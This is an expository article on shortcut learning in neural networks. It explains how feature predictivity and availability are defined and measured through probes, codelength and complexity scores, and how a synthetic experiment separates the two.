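# Feature availability and predictivity: which features neural networks come to use

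## What it means for a feature to be predictive and to be available

Researchers use two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability, to explain which parts of its input a neural network comes to rely on. Predictivity is how often the feature, used alone, gives the right label on the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), a study at Google, introduced this pairing to examine why networks often rely on one feature when another predicts the label just as well or better. The study is part of a wider literature on shortcut learning, in which a network performs well by means that its designers did not intend and that fail once the data change.

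### Training and features

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. To build one, a developer collects examples with their correct labels, such as photographs of birds labeled "waterbird" or "landbird". The network uses a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a photograph's pixels into a probability for each label. A loss function measures how badly those probabilities match the correct labels. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the average loss, applies the changes, and repeats with the next batch of photographs, often many thousands of times. Because the labels are the only guidance in this process, any set of weights with a low enough loss will do, whatever property of the photographs it uses.

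*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) defines a feature in the usual formal way, as a function that takes an input and returns a single number whose sign indicates one of two labels. The predictivity of a feature *f* is the probability that the label *y* equals the sign of *f*(*x*), for an example (*x*, *y*) from the training data. If the two labels are equally common, a predictivity of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and a predictivity of 1 means that the sign always matches the label. Some papers, including *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), use "predictability" for much the same quantity.

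A standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) built it by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, an ocean or lake for water and a bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The bird is the core feature, the one the designer wants the network to use, and its predictivity is 1 because the species determines the label. The background is the shortcut feature, with a predictivity of 0.95. The background is plausibly easier for a network to extract, because a few colours and textures are enough to identify a forest, while telling a gull from a crow may depend on a bill that takes up very few pixels.

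Availability is hard to capture in such a formula, and Paren calls it "much harder to uniquely define mathematically". Hermann and colleagues describe it as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. On its own, this description is circular, because if a feature is judged highly available only because the network used it, its availability cannot explain that use. To explain or predict which features a network uses, availability needs a measure that does not depend on the outcome, such as the size of an object in the picture or the accuracy of a linear probe before the network is trained. A linear probe is a simple linear classifier trained on a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute for each input) while the network itself stays unchanged. If the probe recovers a feature, the activations contain it in an easily readable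 form, but the network may not use it in its own decision.

### What the best possible classifier would do

A claim that a network relies too much on a feature requires a standard for the right amount. The usual standard is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which weighs the features as their statistics warrant and so makes the fewest errors.

In a hypothetical set of blurry photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, the bird's outline indicates the right label 90% of the time and the background 70% of the time. The two clues are independent for each kind of bird, meaning that the background is equally likely to mislead whether or not the outline does. Each clue can be right or misleading, so there are four possible combinations.

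| Outline | Background | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 63% |
| right | wrong | 27% |
| wrong | right | 7% |
| wrong | wrong | 3% |

The clues disagree in 34% of the photographs, and the outline is right in 79% of those cases. The optimal rule therefore follows the outline whenever the two clues disagree.

Log-odds give the same answer and extend to any number of independent clues. The log-odds of a clue are the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, which is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the outline and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the background. The log-odds add when the clues agree, giving about 3, or a 95% chance that both are right, and subtract when they disagree, giving 1.35, or a 79% chance that the outline is right. Because 0.85 is less than 2.20, the background changes the optimal classifier's confidence but never its label.

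That classifier is right on 90% of the photographs. A network that follows the background is right on 70% of them, and on only 21% of those where the clues conflict. How well the clues predict the label cannot explain why a network would follow the background, and the proposed explanation is availability.

Most real features vary by degree, which makes the optimal rule more mixed. If the outline is barely visible and the ocean behind it is unmistakable, the Bayes-optimal classifier may go by the ocean. Because some reliance on a shortcut is therefore correct, Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it for the same data.

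### Ties, and data that favour one feature

In that example, the background was a worse guide than the outline, but often several features predict the label equally well in the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star sat in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each fitted the training data, but the network learned location, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. This preference came from the architecture, since a convolutional network, the usual design for images, could not have learned this shortcut.

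D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training set-up underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. In working systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found that changes as arbitrary as a new random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights among other things, left held-out scores unchanged but altered how the models behaved on specially designed tests. When two features are equally predictive, a forecaster should expect networks to use the more available one more often, but should also expect some individual forecasts to be wrong because of the seed.

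In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label slightly better than the background does. About 240 of the 4,795 training photographs show a bird on a mismatched background, and only 56 of those show a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background is therefore using the less predictive feature, which is stronger evidence of an availability effect than reliance on one of two equally predictive features would be.

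The data can also favour the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks may have carried information that the image itself lacked. If so, the most accurate classifier on that data had to use them, and predictivity alone explains the network's reliance on them. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) bases its formal definition on such cases. It defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the target during training that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information in deployment. The background in Waterbirds falls outside that definition, because the bird alone determines the label. Two papers on "spurious features" may therefore be about different problems, only one of which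 involves availability.

### Why a held-out test set hides the choice

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set, a random portion of the examples set aside before training. This can reveal that a network has only memorised its training photographs, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works as often in the held-out photographs as in the training ones. On the stars and moons, a rule based on location and a rule based on shape would both score 100%. In Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would score 95%.

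Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test photographs weighted to match the training mixture, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Training accuracy did not reveal this gap, because the network labelled every training photograph correctly, including the rare combinations. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%, close to what a classifier using only the background would produce. The gap varies with the training recipe. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% on average and 70.7% on the worst combination for standard training on the same benchmark.

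A model with a higher held-out score can even do worse than another when the test data change. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms used only the ranking of the values they evaluated, so stretching the values without reordering them left the correct prediction unchanged. On ordinary test problems, a model with access to the exact values had an R² of 0.85, against 0.45 for a model restricted to features that stretching does not change. On the stretched problems, the first model's R² fell to 0.23, while the second's stayed at 0.45.

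An incongruent test shows which feature a network uses by presenting inputs on which the two features point to opposite labels, such as a gull in a forest. A network that relies on the bird answers "waterbird", and one that relies on the background answers "landbird". A congruent test, on which both features point to the same label, serves as the control. If a network also does badly on congruent inputs, it may have learned neither feature, and its errors on incongruent inputs are weak evidence of which feature it uses.

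A gap between the two tests does not by itself prove bias, because even an optimal classifier can show one. In the blurry photographs above, the Bayes-optimal classifier is right 95% of the time when the clues agree and 79% when they conflict. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared the gap for their Waterbirds networks with the gap an optimal classifier would show, and found the networks far more sensitive to the background. The test also compares only the features its designer thought of, so a network that classifies displaced stars and moons correctly may be counting white pixels. For this reason, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that when a task is underspecified, a high score on changed data can be accidental.

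### Simplicity bias and the older idea of strength

Much of the literature calls these preferences simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the tendency of learning algorithms such as gradient descent to find solutions that encode simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that the bias exists even before training. The bias often helps, because simple rules tend to carry over to new data, but it does harm when the shortcut is simpler than the core feature.

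The word "simple" is a weak point because it has several competing definitions. Paren lists many of them, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and how well a linear probe reads the feature before training. Paren finds no consensus, though the measures probably agree in most practical cases. The term "availability" avoids this dispute because it refers only to how easily a given network can use a feature, whatever the cause.

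Marty and colleagues measure simplicity by treating learning as compression. A rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus further bits for each training label that it leaves uncertain. In the blurry photographs, the outline leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label and the background about 0.88. If the outline rule took 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the background rule would give the shorter total description up to roughly 2,400 photographs, and the outline rule would beyond that. On images of coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from one feature to another as the data grew, in the order that total description length predicts. More data can therefore stop a network from relying on a shortcut. It can also lead the network to use a complicated cue that holds only in the training environment, which makes the model trained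 on more data less reliable.

Before Hermann and colleagues separated predictivity from availability, theorists tended to speak of a feature's strength. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, made what they called a very strong feature by brightening pictures of dogs and darkening pictures of cats. Brightness then predicted the label perfectly and was very easy to detect, so the experiment doesn't show which property made the network depend on it. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, took the matrix that records how the network's output on each training example responds to a small change in each weight, split it into independent patterns, and defined a feature's strength as the size of its pattern. Strength increases when the network responds more to the feature. It also increases when more examples contain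 the feature, which affects how often the feature alone gives the right label. Hermann and colleagues object that this definition confounds predictivity with availability. We can't tell from a feature's strength alone whether the network would still follow it if it were just as easy to detect but gave the wrong label 30% of the time.

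## Choosing a measure of availability

To predict whether a network will rely on the background or the bird in an image, a researcher needs to measure how easy each one is to extract, without looking at which one the network ends up using. Researchers use four kinds of measure. Decodability is how accurately a simple classifier reads a feature from a network's activations. Extractability is how little data the classifier needs to do so. Complexity is how much computation it takes to get the feature from the input. Signal strength is how large, intense or often repeated the feature is in the input. Any of these measures can be distorted by how predictive the feature is, or by which features the network has already learned to use in training.

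### Decodability

To measure how decodable colour is, a researcher trains a linear probe to predict each object's colour from the activations at one layer. Decodability is the probe's accuracy on new images compared with guessing. The probe learns from the colours, not from the labels of the network's task, so the result does not depend on how well colour predicts those labels. The procedure works even before the network is trained, because a network with random weights still turns different images into different activations.

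Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared this number with what networks later learned. They drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained probes on untrained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image networks. Colour was the most decodable feature, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two of the features predicted perfectly. After training, colour was much more decodable than shape, and shape much more than texture, the same ranking as in the untrained networks.

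This is modest evidence, since it covers only three features in two pairings, and Hermann and Lampinen measured the preference with another probe rather than from the networks' decisions. They did test decisions in a separate experiment on bit strings, and the network again preferred the feature that was easier to decode before training.

Colour, shape and texture ranked in the same order in both networks, but the accuracies behind the ranking varied more. Accuracy fell from layer to layer through the last part of AlexNet. It also differed between architectures. On images of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, probes identified each letter more than 60% of the time from an untrained AlexNet and about 25% of the time from an untrained ResNet-50, where guessing would give 4.3%. Accuracy also can't separate features that probes read perfectly. Colour reached 100% in both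 networks, so a second feature at 100% would tie with it even if that feature took far more data to learn.

A linear probe can also underestimate how available a feature is. Suppose the feature is whether exactly one of two bits equals 1. The activations may encode both bits directly, but no threshold on a weighted sum of the bits separates the two cases where the feature is present from the two where it is absent. The probe does badly, although a network with one more trainable layer could easily combine the bits.

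Whether the measure is circular depends on which network is probed. A probe on an untrained network cannot reflect a preference that does not exist yet. A probe on a pretrained network, one already trained on other data, can help explain what happens when a developer trains it further on a new task (fine-tuning), but not why pretraining made the feature easy to read. A probe on a network that has finished training on the task cannot explain its preference, because training changes decodability. Hermann and Lampinen found that decodability rose for the feature the network had to classify and fell for the others.

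### Extractability and the online code

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that difference as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for every example, but only Alice has the feature's labels, and she sends them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the true label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels.

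Bob can only decode the message if he has the same probe. The online code lets him build it himself:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random seed and its training procedure. They divide the *n* examples into blocks that end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, up to *n*.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each.
3. Both of them train the probe on the labels Bob now has, and Alice uses it to encode the next block.
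4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The online codelength is the total:

L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1 | activations of block *i* + 1)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probe after training on the first *t*ᵢ examples, and the sum runs over every block after the first. Voita and Titov ended their first block after a thousandth of the data and roughly doubled the total sent with each later block, until the eleventh completed the set. A feature that a probe learns from a few examples has a short code, because the probe can encode labels in few bits from early on.

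The figures below are invented. There are 800 examples and two features, A and B, each with two possible values. The blocks end at examples 100, 200, 400 and 800.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits for A | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 examples | 40 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 examples | 40 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 examples | 40 | 40 |
| Total | | 220 | 375 |

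In the last block both probes used 0.1 bits per label, so a test of the finished probes would find no difference between the features. B has the longer code because its probe was still close to guessing after 100 examples and poor after 200. Voita and Titov also split the total into bits for the labels and bits for the probe. If the final probe needs 0.1 bits for every label, the labels account for 80 bits, which leaves 140 bits for A's probe and 295 for B's.

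In a second method, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. This method requires a special kind of probe, while the online code only requires retraining an ordinary one. Both methods are still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

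Codelength grows with the number of examples, so researchers often convert it into compression, the codelength without a probe divided by the online codelength. In the invented example, A has a compression of 800/220, or 3.6, and B has a compression of 2.1. Compression still depends on the size of the data set. With another 800 examples at 0.1 bits each, the figures would be 5.3 and 3.5, although neither feature would be easier to extract. The probing sets for two features should therefore be the same size. They should also have the same class balance, because a rare feature can be encoded in few bits by always guessing that it is absent.

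Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, balanced their probing sets for this reason. They studied BERT, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The shortcut was word overlap, meaning that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. After ordinary fine-tuning, overlap had a compression of 3.2, and the model was right on 38.9% of test sentences built to defeat the shortcut. After fine-tuning with a method meant to discourage the shortcut, compression was 4.9 and accuracy on those sentences was 74.0%. Overlap was easier to extract from the model that relied on it less, so using extractability to rank the fine-tuned models by reliance would put them in the wrong order. A forecast could use the compression in the pretrained model before any fine-tuning,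 which was 1.9.

### Complexity

Complexity measures describe how much computation a feature requires. One definition, which Paren attributes to Shah and colleagues (2020), counts the straight pieces in the simplest decision boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. If the two labels lie on either side of a line, the boundary needs one piece. If one label occupies a middle band with the other label on both sides, it needs two, and each further band adds another. Counting the pieces requires no network, so the measure cannot be circular. But it is of little use on photographs, because nobody can draw the boundary between gulls and crows in pixel space. It also ignores distance, so two features that each need one piece get the same score even if one separates the labels widely and the other barely does.

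Hermann and Lampinen define difficulty by the smallest network that can extract the feature. Paren uses parities to build features of varying difficulty. The input is a string of *d* bits, half of which belong to a hidden subset, and the feature is whether that subset contains an odd number of 1s. To learn the feature, a network has to find the subset. There are 70 possible subsets for 8 bits, 12,870 for 16 bits and 705,432 for 22 bits. The length *d* is fixed before training and does not affect predictivity, which Paren controls separately by giving the wrong answer with a chosen probability.

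Length mixes two difficulties, because a longer string has more bits to combine and more to ignore. When Paren kept the hidden subset at four bits and lengthened only the rest of the string, the effect was usually smaller.

Parities of the same length can also be easy or hard to learn, depending on the network and its training. Accuracy fell faster with length for transformers than for fully connected networks, but label noise hurt transformers less. On 18-bit parities with 80,000 examples, a transformer scored 50.1%, no better than guessing, after 10,000 training steps and 100% after 100,000. Parity length can therefore rank features, but it does not determine which ones a given network will learn.

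### Usable information in an ImageNet network

For features that nobody designed, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used a measure called V-information, or usable information. Ordinary mutual information ignores the effort of extraction. If someone encrypts a photograph, the result contains as much information about the sky as the original did, since the encryption is reversible, but a network could hardly learn from it. V-information avoids this by limiting the reader to a chosen set V of predictors, such as linear ones. For a feature *z* and an input *x*, it is

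I_V(*x* → *z*) = H_V(*z*) − H_V(*z* | *x*)

H_V(*z*) and H_V(*z* | *x*) are each the lowest average value of −log *p* that any predictor in V can reach, where *p* is the probability it gives to the true value of *z*. The predictor has no input in H_V(*z*) and receives *x* in H_V(*z* | *x*). For the linear predictors that Fel and colleagues used, which assume a fixed amount of random error, H_V(*z*) − H_V(*z* | *x*) simplifies to Var(*z*) × R², where Var(*z*) is the variance of the feature and R² is the share of that variance the best linear predictor accounts for.

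They applied this at each of *n* layers of a network and subtracted the average from 1:

K = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ I_V(activations at layer ℓ → *z*)

Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 and a network has four layers. If R² is 0.9 at every layer, K is 0.1 and the feature is simple. If R² is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, K is 0.6, because the network builds most of the feature in the later layers.

Fel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They then split the activations of its second-to-last layer into 10,000 directions, ten per class, using a method that rebuilds each activation from a few directions. They treated each direction as a feature and computed its K on 20,000 photographs. Groups of simple features responded to sky, sea, straight lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. The most complex features responded to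 ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by the average size of its contribution to the network's score for the class the network predicted. Complex features were generally less important than simple ones by the end of training, but not after the first of 90 passes through the data. When they removed the most complex features step by step, performance dropped noticeably, so features that matter little individually still matter together.

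This result fits the idea that networks favour available features, but it does not show that simplicity made the features important. Among the most important 1% of features, complexity fell during training, as if the network had moved its most useful computations into earlier layers, so some features may be simple because the network relied on them. Fel and colleagues also note that common features tend to score as more important than rare ones. Because the features came from natural photographs, the researchers could not hold predictivity constant while complexity varied.

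Circularity is a greater problem for K than for a probe on an untrained network. The features are directions in a trained network, so a feature the network never learned has no score. Training also shapes the layers that supply the score. The method further assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as it can for a linear predictor to read, an assumption that Fel and colleagues say clearly fails early in training. That weakens the comparison between the first pass and the last. K describes well how a trained network computes something. To forecast which features a network will prefer, a researcher would have to choose the features independently and compute K on a network not yet trained on the task, where it amounts to decodability averaged over layers.

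### Signal strength

The remaining measures come from the input alone. If a feature has the value *z* and appears in the input along a direction **w**, its contribution is α*z***w**, and α is its strength. Making the feature brighter raises α directly. Repetition also raises α, but less steeply, because copying a value into *m* pixels gives the same overall length as making a single pixel √*m* times as intense. A patch 112 pixels wide covers four times the area of one 56 pixels wide, so it is twice as strong if every pixel has the same colour. Hermann and colleagues treat magnitude, repetition and the area of an object as versions of one quantity, amplification, which an experimenter can set.

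Theory suggests that a feature's strength should matter, because stronger features account for more of the variation in the data. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work by Saxe and colleagues, who found that networks without nonlinear steps first learn the input features that account for the most variation.

Strength doesn't measure how hard a feature is to compute from the input. Sixteen bright squares covering half a picture are a strong signal, but if the feature is the parity of eight of them, and the network isn't told which eight, it is still hard to learn. Strength and complexity disagree in such cases, so predicting which features a network will use would require both.

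Noise is the least dependable of these measures because it usually changes predictivity as well. Blurring the bird makes its outline harder to extract, but it also lowers the best accuracy any classifier could reach from the outline. If a network then relies on the background, that may be correct. Noise can measure availability only if the best attainable accuracy stays the same.

These quantities come from the input, so they don't depend on which feature the network uses. But area was chosen over, say, hue because earlier experiments had found that networks favour the larger of two objects. The idea that area measures availability is therefore a hypothesis, and it needs testing on networks and data other than those that suggested it.

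### Objections to probing

The main criticism of probes is that they can memorise. Hewitt and Liang tested this in 2019 by giving each word an arbitrary part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. These tags have no basis in the language, so a probe can only get them right by memorising the tag for each word. Voita and Titov repeated the test on the lowest layer of ELMo, a pretrained language model, using a probe with two hidden layers. The probe was right on 96.3% of the arbitrary tags and 93.7% of the real ones, so judging by accuracy, the layer encoded the arbitrary tags better.

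Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to adjust the probe to maximize the gap between its accuracy on real and arbitrary tags. Codelength needed no such adjustment. The online code took 302,000 bits for the arbitrary tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, and codelength ranked them correctly in all ten. Accuracy was also unstable in ordinary comparisons. Of the two ELMo layers above the lowest, the first had higher accuracy with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%), while their codelengths stayed clearly apart.

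Critics also object that probes do well on networks with random weights. This is a serious problem for showing what a language model has learned, but it matters less for availability. The architecture may make a feature easy to extract before any learning takes place, and a probe on an untrained network measures this. A network with random weights still preserves much of its input. In contrast, activations drawn at random for every word have no connection to the text, so a probe can score well on them only by memorising. A researcher who reports decodability in an untrained network should use these random activations, or arbitrary labels, as a control.

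The choice of probe is a further difficulty. A linear probe misses features in nonlinear form, while a large probe may do the work itself. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, respond by treating the network's representation and the probe together as one model and computing its Bayesian evidence:

p(labels | activations, P) = ∫ p(labels | *f*) p(*f* | activations, P) d*f*

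P is a type of probe, and *f* stands for the outputs it might give. The evidence is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over the outputs that type of probe might give before it has seen them. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple to produce the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other sets of labels. For each representation, Immer and colleagues keep the type of probe with the highest evidence. They call that evidence the inductive bias that the representation provides, meaning how far it favours the right solution before the probe has learned anything.

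Across 28 language tasks, Immer and colleagues never found more evidence for random representations than for pretrained ones. The best probe was nonlinear for most tasks on single words or pairs of words, which counts against equating "easy to extract" with "linear". Linear probes could also overfit. On German parts of speech, a linear probe with too little regularization did much better on its training words than on new ones. The approach is close to Voita and Titov's because, as Immer and colleagues note, description length and evidence are equivalent for a probabilistic model. The main difference is that Immer and colleagues choose the probe separately for each representation.

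*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that such methods give a single number for the amount of inductive bias and cannot compare explanations of what produces it. That number may be enough for forecasting, but a developer who wants to make the core feature more available needs to know what produces the bias.

### Where the measures disagree

Paren expects the measures of simplicity to mostly agree, arguing that each reflects how much information it takes to describe a function, but this expectation isn't based on a test. In one partial comparison, Fel and colleagues found that K correlates strongly with a score that counts how many neurons can merge without changing the result much. Both scores describe trained networks, so their agreement provides little evidence about forecasts made before training.

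Closely related measures can also conflict. Voita and Titov's two codes mostly agree, but not in their test of coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). In ELMo's top layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for a version with random weights (54,300 bits) than for the trained model (56,800 bits). The online code was shorter for the trained model (55,000 bits) than for the random version (65,000 bits).

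*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* reports a sharper conflict between measures of a whole network's preference for simple functions. Its experiments made CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, progressively smoother by changing the activation function. In the ResNet-50 version, an existing measure, based on how much the output varies between two images, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. A new measure, which compares sensitivity to coarse patterns with sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. The paper's argument for the new measure is that it responds to the smoothing. This assumes that smoothing makes the network simpler. Neither measure gives the availability of a single feature, so neither can show whether a bird or its background is more available to the network.

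A measure of availability can also depend on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* defines an availability score and finds that it rises when the shortcut agrees with the true label more often. Such a score may still predict which feature a network uses, since availability and predictivity both affect the outcome, but it cannot show which of them was responsible. On Waterbirds, the paper's score also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

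| Measure | Usable before training? | Main confusion | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | Yes, on an untrained or pretrained network | Choice of layer; memorising; ties at 100% | Ranking a few named features in a known architecture |
| Online codelength | Yes, on the same networks | Size and balance of the probing set | Features that finished probes read equally well |
| Bayesian evidence | Yes, on the same networks | Range of probes considered; size of the probing set | Features that may be nonlinear in the activations |
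| Linear pieces | Yes, from the data alone | Ignores how widely the labels are separated | Synthetic data with few dimensions |
| Parity length | Yes, set by the experimenter | Bits to combine and bits to ignore | Synthetic tests with graded difficulty |
| V-information across layers | Yes, but Fel and colleagues used a trained network | Effects of training on the layers | Describing how a trained network computes a feature |
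| Magnitude, repetition, area | Yes, from the input alone | Ignores the computation needed | Images in which the features differ mainly in size or intensity |
| Noise | Yes, from the input alone | Predictivity | Cases where the best attainable accuracy stays the same |

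## Building a test that varies predictivity and availability separately

An experimenter can set some of these quantities, such as amplification, before training starts. This is difficult with photographs, because changing the background can alter both how easy it is to extract and how well it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore generated artificial data from two hidden numbers per example, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They set how well each number predicts the label and, separately, how hard it is to recover from the input. They then compared the trained network's decisions with those of the optimal classifier.

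### Drawing the two features

Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Given the label, the procedure draws the two numbers together from a normal distribution:

(z_s, z_c) given *y* ~ N( (*y*μ_s, *y*μ_c), [1, σ; σ, 1] )

For examples with label +1, z_s has mean μ_s and z_c has mean μ_c, each with a standard deviation of 1. For label −1, the means are −μ_s and −μ_c. The correlation between the two features among examples with the same label is σ.

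The best rule that uses one feature alone is to answer with its sign. That rule is right whenever the random variation has not pushed the number across zero, so the distance of the mean from zero fixes the predictivity ρ:

μ = √2 × erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which is used to compute areas under the bell curve. The mean must be 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9, 1.04 for 0.85, and 0 for 0.5.

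Hermann and colleagues fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and σ at 0.6, and varied the shortcut's predictivity between 0.5 and 0.9. They also repeated their main experiment with σ at 0.4 and 0.8. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and σ is 0.6, the two features point to opposite labels in about 15% of examples. The core feature is right in about two thirds of those, so the training data contain evidence about which feature to trust.

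### Amplification and nesting

The network never receives the two hidden numbers. It receives an input *x* of 100 numbers, which the procedure builds by giving each feature its own random direction **w** of length 1 and adding the results:

*x* = α_s z_s **w**_s + α_c z_c **w**_c

In 100 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the features barely interfere with each other. Only the ratio of the two amplifications matters in this account. Hermann and colleagues made the shortcut at least as strong as the core feature, and 64 times as strong in one setting.

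Amplification does not change predictivity, because the signs of the hidden numbers stay the same and a classifier that knows the two directions can divide each feature by its amplification.

Nesting makes a feature harder to recover without making it weaker. The procedure passes the feature's 100-number embedding through η layers of an untrained random network. Each layer rotates the numbers and then squashes them with tanh, an S-shaped function whose output stays between −1 and 1. Both steps are reversible, so the information survives, but the trained network has to undo more steps as η increases.

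The main experiments used no nesting. In a separate experiment, Hermann and colleagues gave both features an amplification of 0.1 and squashed both embeddings, so that neither feature had a simple linear form in the input. They then passed only the core feature through further layers. Because both features had the same amplification, any change in the network's preference as they added these layers came from nesting depth.

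### Training and probing

The training set has 3,200 examples, with another 1,000 for validation. The default model is a fully connected network with eight layers of 128 units and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It trains for 100 passes through the data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in batches of 64 examples.

After training, the experimenter tests the network on a grid of 900 artificial examples. The grid combines 30 evenly spaced values of z_s, from −3μ_s to +3μ_s, with 30 values of z_c, from −3μ_c to +3μ_c. The experimenter turns each pair into an input with the same embedding and records the network's decision, *ŷ*. The two features have opposite signs at 450 of the grid points.

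The reliance score compares how closely the decisions follow each sign:

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(z_s)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(z_c)| )

The sums run over the *n* = 900 grid points. A classifier should score +1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature, but this works only if *ŷ* takes the values 0 and 1. A network that follows the shortcut then outputs 1 on the 450 points where z_s is positive, so the first sum is 450, the second is 0 and the score is 1. If *ŷ* takes the values −1 and +1, the first sum is 900 and the score is 2. The procedure codes its labels as −1 and +1, so anyone who implements the formula must first recode the decisions as 0 and 1.

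### Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance

To get the shortcut bias, the experimenter subtracts the optimal classifier's reliance on the same grid. When two classes have normal distributions with the same spread, the optimal classifier adds the features with fixed weights and answers with the sign of the total. Hermann and colleagues found the weights with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for this case. Up to a common factor, they are:

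- shortcut: μ_s − σμ_c = 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27
- core: μ_c − σμ_s = 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.66

The optimal classifier therefore weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut, although their predictivities differ by only 0.05. The correlation causes most of this difference in weight. When random variation pushes the core feature the wrong way, it tends to push the shortcut the wrong way too, so the shortcut adds little independent evidence. Using both features gives 90.7% accuracy, compared with 90% for the core feature alone.

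Amplifying the shortcut makes these weights harder to reach. If the shortcut is 64 times as strong in the input, a network must weight the core direction about 160 times as heavily as the shortcut direction to match the optimal classifier.

The features conflict on 450 grid points. The optimal classifier follows the core feature on 380 of them and the shortcut on the other 70, where z_s is large and z_c is close to zero. These counts are the two sums, so the classifier's reliance is (2/900) × (70 − 380) = −0.69.

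Suppose a network follows the shortcut on 180 of the conflicting points and the core feature on 270. Its reliance is −0.20, and its shortcut bias is −0.20 + 0.69 = 0.49. The network follows the core feature in most conflicts but still relies on the shortcut far more than the data's statistics justify.

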